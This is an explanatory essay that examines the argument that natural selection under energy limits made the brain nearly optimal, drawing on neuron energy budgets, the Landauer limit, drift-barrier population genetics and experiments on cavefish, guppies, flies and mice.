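# Evolution under energy constraints as an argument that the brain is nearly optimal

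## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The energy argument for brain optimality is an argument from evolution. It starts from how much fuel a brain burns, and it ends with the conclusion that natural selection has brought the brain close to the most energy-efficient computer that physics permits. Neuroscientists use parts of it to explain why neurons have the features they do. People who forecast AI hardware have taken up the whole of it, because it bears on how far machines could outdo brains. Step by step, it runs:

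1. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and takes about 20% of the energy the body uses at rest.
2. Energy that an animal spends on its brain is lost to growth and reproduction.
3. An inherited change that lets a brain do the same work for less energy therefore gives its carriers more descendants, and it spreads.
4. Nervous systems have existed for some 600 million years, which leaves time for a great many such changes.
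5. So the design of neurons and brains is by now efficient.
6. So the brain is near the physical limit of efficient computation.

Steps 5 and 6 are different claims, though they are easy to confuse. "Efficient" in step 5 can mean only that selection has removed the waste it could. Step 6 compares the brain with every device the laws of physics permit, including ones no animal could grow, so someone can accept everything through step 5 and still reject step 6.

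The opening figures are widely accepted. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives the same 2% and 20%, and adds that in early childhood the brain can take up to half of the body's basic energy needs. The second step is part of what biologists call the expensive brain hypothesis, the idea that the brain's energy use limits its size even where a bigger brain would help. Evidence from warm-blooded animals, reviewed in *Does the expensive brain hypothesis apply to amphibians and reptiles?* (2023), gives the hypothesis a fair amount of support. Larger brains trade off against growth and reproduction in many lineages, and brains are smaller where animals face seasonal scarcity or unavoidable starvation. According to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023), an animal also cannot reduce its brain's energy supply when food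 runs out.

The third step needs the qualifier "the same work" because selection acts on a brain's benefits and its energy use together, as Niven and Laughlin (2008) stress in *Energy limitation as a selective pressure*. A brain that uses less energy but produces worse behaviour may well be selected against. Humans are the obvious example of a lineage in which selection favoured complex behaviour despite the high energy use it required.

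Some researchers hold the argument in close to its full form. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, start from 0.6 billion years of neural evolution and write that "one expects that microscopic neural processes are optimal". They do not extend this to whole organisms. They reason that small parts can become optimal when their surroundings, such as the chemistry inside the body, have stayed the same for a very long time. Because they expect this optimality, they see a "glaring failure" in need of explanation when a neuron's computation appears to use more than a hundred million times the theoretical minimum energy.

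Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, makes a stronger claim. Evolution, he wrote in 2022, "developed near-optimal nanotech quickly" and then slowly built up larger structures. In his essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he puts the brain within about a factor of ten of thermodynamic limits for its size. Others claim only something like step 5. In *Principles of Neural Design*, Sterling and Laughlin (2015) expect to find "nothing superfluous" in a brain, only mechanisms that are worth the resources they use.

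The reply to the argument is that selection could only improve brains made of cells, membranes and ions, and only in small steps. Any optimum it reached is an optimum for that kind of brain, and the limits of physics may be far beyond it.

### How a neuron signals and where the fuel goes

A neuron depends on differences in salt concentration between its inside and outside. Its membrane is a thin fatty film that charged atoms (ions) can cross only through proteins, some of which are ion pumps. In each cycle, the main pump splits one molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells make from glucose and oxygen, and uses the energy to push three sodium ions out of the cell and bring two potassium ions in. This leaves the cell with little sodium and plenty of potassium inside, and with a steady voltage across the membrane called the resting potential. In Levy and colleagues' worked example, this voltage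 is −66 millivolts, with the inside negative relative to the outside.

Other proteins are channels, pores that open and close. When a sodium channel opens, sodium flows into the cell down the gradient that the pumps built up, and the voltage rises. This flow needs no additional energy, but the pumps use energy afterwards to carry the sodium back out.

A signal begins at a synapse, the junction between two neurons. The sending neuron releases a chemical, usually glutamate in the cortex, which opens channels in the receiving neuron. Sodium enters through them and raises the voltage there slightly. One packet of the chemical raises it by about 1 millivolt, according to Sterling and Laughlin. Thousands of these inputs arrive on the neuron's branches, and their effects add up near the start of the axon, the fibre that carries the neuron's output. Inhibitory synapses and leaks counteract the rise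 in voltage.

If the sum raises the voltage at the start of the axon by about 16 millivolts, it reaches a threshold at which sodium channels there begin to open in large numbers. The sodium that enters raises the voltage further, which opens still more channels, and the voltage jumps by about 100 millivolts. Then the sodium channels shut, potassium flows out through its own channels, and the voltage falls back to rest. This pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the axon. At the far end it lets in calcium, which triggers the release of glutamate onto the next neurons.

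Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, estimated how much energy each stage uses. They used rat anatomy and recordings to estimate how many ions cross the membrane in each process, then converted those counts into amounts of ATP. Their figures for signalling energy differ a good deal between the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement.

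| Use of signalling energy | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellar cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Receptors on the receiving side of synapses | 50% | 22% |
| Spikes | 21% | 17% |
| Holding the resting potential | 20% | 54% |
| Releasing transmitter | 5% | 4% |
| Recycling transmitter | 4% | 3% |

Most of this energy goes into pumping sodium. The cerebellum uses so much on the resting potential because it has a huge number of tiny cells with long axons, and each axon must maintain its voltage whether or not it carries a spike. White matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, is a more extreme case. Only 18% of its energy goes to signalling, according to Jamadar and colleagues, who count the resting potential separately.

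These budgets are model estimates, and they have changed. An earlier version attributed 47% of cortical signalling energy to spikes because it relied on measurements from the squid giant axon, whose spikes use energy inefficiently. Howarth and colleagues' newer estimate assumes that a quarter of all energy goes to housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out molecules. Their total of about 27 micromoles of ATP per gram of cortex per minute is a little low compared with direct measurements in rats, which give 33 to 50.

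### Thermal noise and the cost of erasing a bit

Molecules in the brain are surrounded by warm water and constantly collide. The energy scale of these collisions is kT, Boltzmann's constant times absolute temperature, which is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A signal has to stand out against this thermal noise. A molecular switch with a barrier of 1 kT between its two positions would flip at random almost at once, while a barrier of 40 kT would hold it for a long time. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases roughly 20 to 25 kT of usable energy, which is well above the noise.

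The Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out, is the least heat that a device gives off when it erases one bit. Erasing means forcing a two-state memory into one fixed state, whatever it held before. Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston (2013), in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, use an example of Richard Feynman's that shows where the number comes from. Imagine a box of gas in which the particles' position stores an answer: right half for "yes", left half for "no". One particle is enough. To erase the answer, let the particle wander through the whole box, then push it into the left half with a piston. A one-particle gas in a volume V pushes back with a pressure of kT/V, so squeezing it slowly from the full volume V₁ to half of that takes work

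W = kT ln(V₁ / ½V₁) = kT ln 2.

The surroundings hold the particle at a constant temperature, so it ends with the same energy it started with, and all the work leaves the box as heat. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, each erasure takes roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work, or more if the piston moves quickly. One ATP molecule could in principle supply the energy for about thirty erasures.

The limit applies only to erasing bits. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, which *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an essay written in reply to Cannell, illustrates with a hard drive coasting through space. Arithmetic has no minimum either, as long as it discards no information. A machine that adds two eight-bit numbers and keeps only the sum loses about eight bits, so it must dissipate at least about 8 kT ln 2 of energy. If it also kept one of the two numbers, it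 could recover the other by subtraction, and the minimum would be zero.

Levy and colleagues argue that a neuron erases information once per spike. The neuron starts at its resting voltage, stores the charge from each input on its membrane, fires when the total reaches threshold, and returns to rest. After the reset, its voltage is the same whichever inputs came in, so the cycle destroys information and the Landauer limit applies to it.

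### Selection and the kinds of optimum

Natural selection acts on inherited differences that already exist in a population. Biologists measure a variant's advantage by its selection coefficient, s. If s = 0.001, carriers leave on average 0.1% more offspring than non-carriers. An advantage of that size compounds over generations, although chance also changes how common the variant is and can outweigh an advantage that is small enough. Selection favours a change for its immediate effect in an animal otherwise much like its parents, not for a benefit that would appear only in combination with several other changes.

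A lineage can therefore end at a local optimum, a design that no small available change improves, though a distant design may be better. Similarly, a climber in fog who only steps upwards will reach the top of some hill, but it may well be a low one.

A constrained optimum is the best design that a stated set of materials, sizes and methods allows. The best possible wooden bridge is a constrained optimum, even if a steel bridge would be better. The brain could therefore fall short of perfection in two ways. Selection might have stopped at a local optimum, leaving neurons worse than the best that cells could do. Or neurons might be as good as cells allow, but cells might be a poor material for a computer. A physical limit, by contrast, applies to every device, whatever it is made of.

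"Best" also needs a measure, and there is usually more than one. A Pareto frontier is the set of designs that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, drawing on the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey, puts the firing rate at which a neuron conveys the most information at 250 spikes per second, and the rate that conveys the most information per ATP at under 10. Neither rate is better for both information and energy economy, so both can lie on the frontier. A neuron firing 400 times a second would convey less information than one firing at 250 and use more energy, so it would be off the frontier.

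A frontier is always relative to a set of designs, and the term doesn't specify which set. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a post that closed a contest for checking Cannell's claims, summarises him as claiming that the brain is on the Pareto frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, and that this frontier is a fundamental physical one. The second claim is much stronger than the first, because a brain on the frontier of what cells can do might be far inside the frontier of what physics allows.

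### Three standards of comparison

How close the brain is to optimal therefore depends on what it is compared with. The narrowest standard, and the only one that step 5 of the argument needs, is the best device that evolution could build from cells. By this standard, the brain is compared only with other arrangements of membranes, channels, pumps and synapses, which must also grow from a single cell, repair themselves and run on food at body temperature.

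The next benchmark is the best irreversible device of any material. An irreversible or "conventional" computer turns all the energy of each signal into heat. Today's ordinary chips work this way, and in Cannell's view so do brains. Such a device uses more than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 for each bit, because a signal must carry many kT to be read reliably through the noise. Cannell puts the energy for a reliable bit at around 1 electronvolt, some fifty times the Landauer limit. When critics pressed him on the word "limit", he answered that he had meant the limit for conventional computers.

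The broadest standard is the best device that physics allows. This includes reversible computers, which keep enough information to run every step backwards and can therefore, in principle, recover nearly all the energy of their signals. They have to dissipate energy only when they erase bits. They count under this standard even if Cannell is right to doubt that they will be practical at room temperature in the foreseeable future, because a physical limit does not depend on what engineers can build. The brain itself may not be wholly irreversible. Michael Frank, a researcher in reversible computing, thinks that some brain processes that play a part in computation could be close to reversible, but that nobody knows enough to say either way, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020).

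Non-specialists most often see the brain compared with the computers now on sale, which is a different standard from those above. Haueis and Colaço (2025), in *Metabolic considerations for cognitive modeling*, call the brain significantly more energy-efficient than most modern computers. This comparison doesn't show how far either is from the maximum possible efficiency.

The same mechanism can be efficient by one standard and inefficient by another. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), gives the example of biological systems that use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. This is extremely inefficient compared with the Landauer limit, but it might still be the least energy-intensive way for a cell to communicate those bits.

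## How strongly selection acts on the energy a brain uses

The third step of the argument requires energy-saving mutations to spread, and whether one does depends on how much energy it saves. Saving a billionth of a brain's fuel would make no difference to how many descendants an animal has, while saving a tenth surely would. Population geneticists can estimate how large a saving must be to matter if they know how many extra offspring a saving of a given size produces and how easily chance can outweigh that advantage.

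### From energy to offspring

The effect of energy use on selection is easiest to calculate for a bacterium, which has to gather a certain amount of energy before it can divide. A mutation that makes it build a useless protein raises that amount slightly, so the bacterium divides slightly later and its descendants gradually fall behind those of its neighbours. Biologists have long assumed that the fractional disadvantage roughly equals the fractional increase in energy, so a mutation that adds 0.1% to the energy budget brings a disadvantage of about 0.1%. Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick mentioned this idea in passing in 1980, and Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov turned it into a practical method in *The Bioenergetic Costs of a Gene* (2015). They counted the ATP that a cell spends on copying a gene, transcribing it into RNA and making its protein, then divided the total by the cell's lifetime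 energy budget.

Lynch's later textbook chapter, *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), separates two kinds of cost: the ATP that the cell splits, and the ATP that it could have made from the raw materials it built into the new structure. For a cell that divides in two, the chapter puts the disadvantage at ln 2 (about 0.69) times the fractional cost.

Animals don't divide in two, so it isn't obvious that the same rule applies to them. Ilker and Hinczewski (2018), in *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation between metabolic costs*, derived it from a model of growth that covers animals as well as cells. In the model, the power that an organism has available at rest goes into maintaining the body it has and building more of it:

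Π = B·m + E·(dm/dt)

Here Π is the resting power, m is body mass, B is the power needed to maintain each gram, and E is the energy needed to build a new one. A wasteful mutation raises B or E. Less power is then left for growth, and the animal takes longer to reach the size at which it breeds. Its birth rate is ln(R_b) divided by the time it takes to breed, where R_b is the average number of offspring per individual. For small changes, this gives

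s_c ≈ −ln(R_b) × (δC_T / C_T)

where C_T is the organism's total resting energy use over one generation, δC_T is the extra energy that the mutation uses, and s_c is the part of the selection coefficient that comes from energy alone. The minus sign means that extra cost is a disadvantage, so a saving is an advantage of the same size.

The factor ln(R_b) is close to one when an animal has few offspring: 0.69 for two, 1.1 for three and 4.6 for a hundred. The rule of thumb therefore understates the benefit of saving energy for a fish or an insect that lays many eggs, although not by much given how widely the number of offspring varies between species. Ilker and Hinczewski checked the rest of the approximation against growth data. It came within 15% of the exact answer for single-celled organisms and always gave the right order of magnitude for animals.

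The formula assumes that a mutation changes only energy use. This assumption matters more for brains than for bacteria. Ilker and Hinczewski write the full selection coefficient as s_c + s_a, where s_a covers every other effect, and for a change to the nervous system s_a could easily be the larger term. Suppose a mutation saves 0.1% of a human brain's energy, giving it an advantage of about 0.0002. If it also slows reactions enough to lower the chance of surviving to breed by 0.05%, it is harmful overall.

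The formula also assumes that saved energy goes into earlier breeding. An animal that breeds only in spring, or that can't breed until it finds a nest site, might gain much less. Food may not be what limits its reproduction. Lynch's chapter makes the same point about cells. If a cell is short of nitrogen or iron and so has more energy than it can use, part of the calculated energy use may not affect its reproduction.

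Lynch's ATP counts are also disputed. Martin (2026) argues in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* that they are far too high, because they would require the bacterium *E. coli* to get about 120 ATP from each molecule of glucose, which is thermodynamically impossible. This matters for claims about how much energy particular genes require, but much less for brains, because the brain's share of the energy budget is estimated from measurements of metabolism and doesn't depend on the ATP needed to build proteins.

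### The drift barrier

Even a useful mutation can disappear by chance, because its first carrier may die young or pass on the other copy of the gene. These accidents, called genetic drift, matter less in larger populations, where they average out. Geneticists measure the strength of drift by the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would show as much drift as the real one. Nₑ is usually far smaller than the number of living individuals. Ilker and Hinczewski give typical values of about 10,000 for vertebrates, a million for invertebrates and a billion or more for many bacteria.

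In organisms that carry two copies of each gene, such as animals, drift overwhelms selection when the selection coefficient is much smaller than about 1/(2Nₑ). Biologists call this threshold the drift barrier and describe effects below it as invisible to selection.

It is a gradual threshold, as a standard formula of the geneticist Motoo Kimura shows. Compared with a mutation that has no effect at all, a new mutation with advantage s is more likely to take over the population by a factor of

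S / (1 − e^(−S)), where S = 4Nₑs.

At the barrier, S is 2 and the factor is 2.3. A mutation with a tenth of that advantage is only 10% more likely to take over than a neutral one, and a mutation with ten times the advantage is 20 times as likely. Harmful mutations follow the same formula with a negative S. A harmful mutation at the barrier still takes over about 31% as often as a neutral one, while one that is ten times as harmful almost never does.

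The human brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy, so a mutation that saves a fraction f of the brain's energy saves about 0.2f of the whole budget. If the factor ln(R_b) is one, s is also about 0.2f. With an Nₑ of 10,000, the barrier is 1/20,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. Setting 0.2f equal to this gives f = 0.00025, so selection can barely act on savings below about 0.025% of the brain's energy, or 5 milliwatts for a brain that runs on 20 watts.

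The result depends on population size and on the brain's share of the energy budget, which is well under 20% in many animals.

| Effective population size | Drift barrier | Brain's share of resting energy | Brain saving at the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% | 0.025% |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20% | 0.00025% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5% | 0.001% |

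The last row is the most realistic for an insect. Although an insect's brain uses a smaller share of its energy, selection in a population of that size can act on savings 25 times smaller than it can in humans.

The human figure can be compared with the energy budget for the cortex, which uses about half of the brain's energy. Howarth and colleagues estimate that three quarters of the cortex's energy goes to signalling, and half of that to the receiving side of synapses. If the same proportions hold in humans, a mutation that cut the receiving side's energy use by 1% would save about 0.19% of the brain's energy, more than seven times the barrier. A mutation that cut the energy used to recycle transmitter by 1% would save about 0.015%, which is below the barrier. Selection should therefore have refined the most energy-intensive processes in the cortex far more closely than the minor ones.

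The threshold for humans may be somewhat lower than 0.025%, because the growth model depends on energy use up to the age of breeding. The brain uses a larger share of the body's energy in childhood, and if that share averaged 40% over the whole period of growth, the threshold would be about 0.013%.

A mutation above the barrier can still disappear. A new mutation with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of taking over, even if the effective population is as large as the real one. A mutation that saved 1% of the human brain's energy would have an s of 0.002 and would disappear more than 99 times in 100. It would have to arise about 250 times, on average, before one copy took over. The 600 million years in the fourth step of the argument allow time for the same mutation to arise repeatedly, provided it can arise at all.

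### Does the barrier show up in real organisms?

The best test comes from amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. *The Costs of Cellular Features* reports that a cell needs between 12 ATP (for glycine) and 71 ATP (for tryptophan) to make one, and calculates when selection could favour replacing a tryptophan with a glycine. A bacterium needs about 3 × 10¹⁰ ATP to build itself. If it carries 10,000 copies of a protein, one such replacement saves 59 × 10,000 ATP, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of that total. Selection can act on a saving of this size if the effective population size (Nₑ) is above about 40,000. If the bacterium carries only 10 copies, Nₑ has to be above 40 million. For a typical animal cell, the required Nₑ ranges from 40,000 for the most abundant proteins to 4 billion for the scarcest, and no animal has an Nₑ anywhere near 4 billion.

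Bacteria save energy in the way this predicts. In *E. coli* and one other species, the amino acids in abundant proteins take, on average, nearly 10% less energy to make than those in scarce ones. The difference is about 3% in the flour beetle and 1% in yeast. Yeast populations are probably larger than beetle populations, so the savings don't consistently increase with population size, but they are larger in bacteria than in the other two species, as expected.

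DNA is a similar case. *E. coli* uses about 100 ATP for each extra base pair, the basic unit of DNA, according to *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*. This is a disadvantage of around 10⁻⁸, just enough for selection to act on in a bacterial population of 100 million. An animal cell takes a thousand times more energy to build, and animal populations are much smaller. Even with an Nₑ of a million, selection is unlikely to remove an insertion because of the energy it uses unless it is more than 10,000 base pairs long. The genomes of multicellular organisms are around a thousand times larger than those of bacteria, mostly because of DNA that doesn't code for protein.

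Small inefficiencies can build up when each one falls below the barrier. Suppose mutations kept adding minor drains to the human brain, each using 0.02% of its energy. Selection would do little about any one of them, but 500 would use 10% of the brain's energy. Nobody has shown that neurons carry a load like this. Mutations can also remove drains, so a large load would build up only if they tended to add more drains than they removed. Still, the calculation gives a reason to doubt that every microscopic neural process must be optimal, at least in animals with small populations.

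The drift barrier can't explain a large shortfall in energy efficiency. A single available mutation that saved 10% of the human brain's energy without harming its function would have a selection coefficient of 0.02, or 400 times the barrier.

### What nervous tissue costs living animals

These numbers assume that energy was scarce enough to matter, and evidence for that has to come from studies of real animals. The simplest cases involve animals that have lost nervous tissue. The Mexican tetra, a small river fish, has an eyed form that lives at the surface and an eyeless form that lives in caves. *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2015) calculates how much energy the surface form uses for its eyes and its optic tectum, the part of the brain that processes visual signals. The total was 15% of resting metabolism in a 1-gram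 fish but 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body.

If a cavefish could turn all of that energy into earlier breeding, losing its visual system would give it an advantage of at least 0.05 to 0.15. This would be at least 1,000 times the barrier for a population of 10,000 and at least 100 times the barrier for a cave population of 1,000, so selection on energy could have removed the eyes quickly.

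Whether it did is less certain. In total darkness, mutations that damage the eyes do no harm, so eyes can decay even if losing them brings no advantage. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* notes that few studies have checked whether food is scarce in the tetra's caves. Charles Breder, perhaps the most experienced observer of the fish there, doubted that it was, though conditions may have been different when the fish first arrived. A cave-dwelling electric fish from South America fits the energy explanation poorly, because it has lost its eyes but still generates electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy budget. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* concludes that these fish have enough food and that their eyes probably disappeared through neutral mutation.

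Separate evidence suggests that the Mexican tetra has been under pressure to save energy. Surface fish raise their metabolism every day and lower it every night, even in constant darkness, but the cave fish have lost this rhythm. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014) compared each form under its natural lighting and found that the cave fish use 27% less energy as a result. This saving is unrelated to vision and is larger than the energy the whole visual system uses. It is therefore more plausible that the fish lost their eyes because of pressure to save energy, although mutation may well have contributed too.

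Comparisons like these can't show cause and effect as well as an experiment can. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues ran one in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs and Benefits* (2013). They bred three lines of guppies for larger brains and three for smaller ones, starting each replicate with 75 pairs. A guppy's brain can only be weighed after death, so they let each pair breed before killing the parents and weighing their brains. They chose the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body size. The lines differed in relative brain size by 9% after two generations and by up to 14% after three.

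Large-brained females did better at a learning task that involved telling different numbers of objects apart. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and about 19% fewer offspring in their first broods. In later work on the same lines, large-brained fish also grew more slowly when young, and *Large brains, short life* reported that they died younger. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* found that they did not make up for their smaller guts by digesting food better or being keener to eat.

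The guppy experiment found a larger drop in reproduction than the brain's energy use would predict. If a guppy's brain took 10% of its resting energy, a brain 9% larger would add just under 1% to its energy budget. By the energy formula, reproduction would then fall by a few per cent at most, far less than the observed 19%. Something else was presumably involved, such as the smaller gut, the resources needed to grow a larger brain, or genes that affect several organs at once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that larger brains reduce reproduction in guppies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the energy those brains use. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who has studied the energy demands of human brains, was wary of extending the result to other species.

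### The price of better signals

The optimality argument is mostly about the efficiency of neurons, and brain size is only an indirect guide to that. More direct evidence comes from *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (Niven, Anderson and Laughlin, 2007), which compared the same type of light-sensing cell in four fly species, from the tiny fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* to the large, fast-flying blowfly and fleshfly.

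The researchers put an electrode into each cell, showed it the same randomly flickering light many times, and recorded its voltage. They treated the part of the response that repeated each time as signal and the rest as noise, and used the ratio of the two at each frequency to calculate how many bits per second the cell transmitted. They also measured the cell's voltage and electrical resistance to calculate the flow of ions across the membrane, and from that the ATP that the pumps needed to reverse it. By this estimate, a blowfly cell in bright light used 7 × 10⁹ ATP molecules per second, close to the 6.5 × 10⁹ that other researchers had estimated from the oxygen the retina uses.

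In bright light, the fruit fly's cells transmitted about 200 bits per second. The large flies' cells transmitted about 1,000, five times as many, but used 25 times as much energy. Even at the same information rate, a blowfly cell used about ten times as much ATP per bit as a fruit fly cell. Part of the reason is that every cell used about a fifth of its maximum energy in complete darkness to stay ready to respond, and cells with greater capacity used more energy in this state.

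Biophysics may explain why each increase in capacity takes more energy than the last. A cell can transmit more information by reducing noise or responding faster. To reduce noise, it needs more of the tiny membrane folds that catch light, which adds membrane for ions to leak across. Information grows only with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so each further improvement in that ratio adds less. To respond faster, the cell has to let more potassium through its membrane, which pumps then use energy to bring back.

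Across the four species, energy use rose roughly as the 1.7th power of the maximum information rate. Niven and colleagues call the exponent preliminary because it comes from only four points. If it is about right, a blowfly with 20% more visual capacity than it needed would use 36% more energy on these cells. On standby alone, the cells use energy equal to about 2% of the fly's resting metabolism, so in full daylight they use the equivalent of about 10%, and the unneeded capacity would add another 3.6%. That increase is tens of thousands of times the barrier for an insect population of a million.

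This means selection should strongly favor the loss of capacity that an animal doesn't use, and male blowflies fit this pattern. Their forward-facing photoreceptors, which view approaching objects through better optics, have higher information rates than those facing sideways or backwards. However, Niven and colleagues measured how much energy performance requires and only inferred selection from that. Their results also concern the trade-off in existing cells, and don't show whether a different kind of cell could perform better while using less energy.

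Mice can move along a similar trade-off within their own lifetimes. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) gave adult male mice less food until they weighed 15% less, and kept them at that weight for weeks. They let the mice eat their fill before each recording so that short-term hunger would not affect the results, then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the awake mice watched films of natural scenes.

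The excitatory synaptic currents were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice, and so was the ATP needed to reverse them. Yet the neurons fired just as often. Their membranes had become less leaky, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting voltage had moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold. These adjustments also amplified random fluctuations. Neurons that normally fire for lines at one angle fired more often for lines at other angles, and their tuning became 32% broader.

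The underfed mice could still see well enough for most purposes. In a water maze where mice had to swim towards the correct one of two striped patterns, they did as well as the others when the patterns differed by 10 degrees, but worse when they differed by 7.5. The neurons' loss of precision depended on leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. Their precision returned when Padamsey and colleagues restored leptin to its normal level without restoring the lost weight.

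This is direct evidence that precision requires energy and that a mammal's brain can save energy by giving up some precision when food is short. Reducing synaptic currents alone would save about a sixth of the energy that these cells use for electrical signalling, but the effect on the whole brain is unknown.

In a follow-up study, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024) had to cut female mice's food by 39% to produce the same weight loss that a 27% cut had produced in males. Even then, the females' leptin levels, cortical energy use and cortical precision did not fall significantly. The measured changes were in the same direction as in males but about half the size, so a small effect is still possible. Earlier studies found that underfed female mice lose muscle and bone more readily than males do and suppress reproduction. The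 female body seems to protect the cortex and find the energy elsewhere.

Padamsey and colleagues' earlier paper describes experiments in which starved fruit flies shut down the neural pathways they need for long-term memory. When researchers switched the pathways back on, the flies formed memories again, but fewer of them survived. So the energy a small set of neurons uses can affect whether a fly survives, at least when it is starving.

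### Where large brains get their energy

The best-known argument about brains and energy is the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995. Humans have much larger brains than other apes, yet their resting metabolism did not seem unusually high for their size. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is small for a primate of human size. They suggested that a better diet allowed the gut to shrink, and that the energy saved went to the brain.

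Later tests have mostly gone against this trade-off as a general rule for mammals. In *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) compared organ weights in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. If the brain competes with the gut for energy, species with larger brains should have smaller guts. After adjusting for fat-free body mass, they found no such relationship for the gut or any other organ that uses a lot of energy. Larger-brained mammals did tend to have less body fat. Fat stores and larger brains may be alternative ways to survive food shortages, since fat lets an animal go without food and a larger brain helps it find some.

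Results vary among other groups of animals. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that larger brains go with smaller guts in the cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika. Larger brains also go with more parental care, which could help supply the energy to grow them. In two kinds of rodent, populations high in the mountains have smaller brains than their lowland relatives. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* interprets this as a sign that the resources for growing and running the brain, including oxygen as well as food, are limited.

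Humans also seem to have increased their total energy use. In *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, Herman Pontzer and colleagues (2016) measured daily energy use in humans and the other great apes by tracking how fast labelled water left their bodies. After adjusting for body size, they found that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, and exceed gorillas and orangutans by even more. A human brain uses perhaps 300 kilocalories a day and is about three times the size of a great ape's, so the extra brain tissue uses roughly 200. The increase in total energy use could supply all of that without a smaller gut.

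This evidence counts against the idea that a fixed energy supply limited brain size. Lineages have met the energy needs of larger brains in several ways. Isler and van Schaik suggest in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that differences in relative brain size between primates may come mostly from how well each species can avoid the disadvantages of a larger brain.

It weakens the optimality argument much less, because that argument doesn't need a ceiling on energy use, only that an animal can make good use of any energy its brain saves. Whether a lineage fuels its brain by having a smaller gut, carrying less fat or spending more hours finding food, it would still be better off with a brain that worked equally well on less energy. Humans may have had especially much to gain, because they had to find more food to use more energy overall.

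Jan Karbowski, a theoretical neuroscientist, raises a different doubt in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex* (2014). He argues that energy strongly constrains the organisation of the cortex only when its blood supply falls below a certain level or rises above another. Between those levels, he considers the constraint rather soft, and he sees the cortex as a compromise between several conflicting aims. If he is right, energy constraints may have had little effect on much of the cortex's structure.

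But selection can still act strongly on the cortex's energy use when the constraint is soft, because even a brain with an ample blood supply burns fuel that the rest of the body could use. Selection fades only when the animal has no use for the extra energy, as in a run of good years. The long-term effect then depends on the average advantage across generations. If savings mattered in only one generation out of ten, the average advantage would be a tenth as large, and the smallest saving that selection could act on in humans would rise from 0.025% of the brain's energy to 0.25%.

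### How strong the pressure was

Even after a generous discount of that kind, selection could act on changes of a fraction of a per cent in the energy the human brain uses. For a typical vertebrate, whose brain uses 5% of its resting energy, the same discount means that the smallest change selection could act on is about 1%. For insects and other animals with large populations, it is closer to a hundredth of a per cent. The experimental evidence for energy limits is also strongest in small animals, such as flies and young fish. The mouse results show that these limits also affect the mammalian cortex under at least some conditions.

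The case for near-optimality is stronger for the brain's basic parts because they are old. Humans inherited their sodium channels, ion pumps and synapses from small, early animals whose populations were probably much larger than those of apes. Selection could have tuned these parts more finely in those ancestors than in humans. Features that appeared only in large-brained mammals have evolved for less time and in smaller populations, so they are more likely to be wasteful. Many neurons do have features that save energy, such as low firing rates and synapses that often fail to transmit.

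Selection pressure was therefore strong enough to support the third step of the argument for any sizeable energy saving. If brains still use far more energy than physics requires, weak selection is a poor explanation, and a better one would have to account for why no mutation offered the saving.

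## Energy-saving features found in neurons and brains

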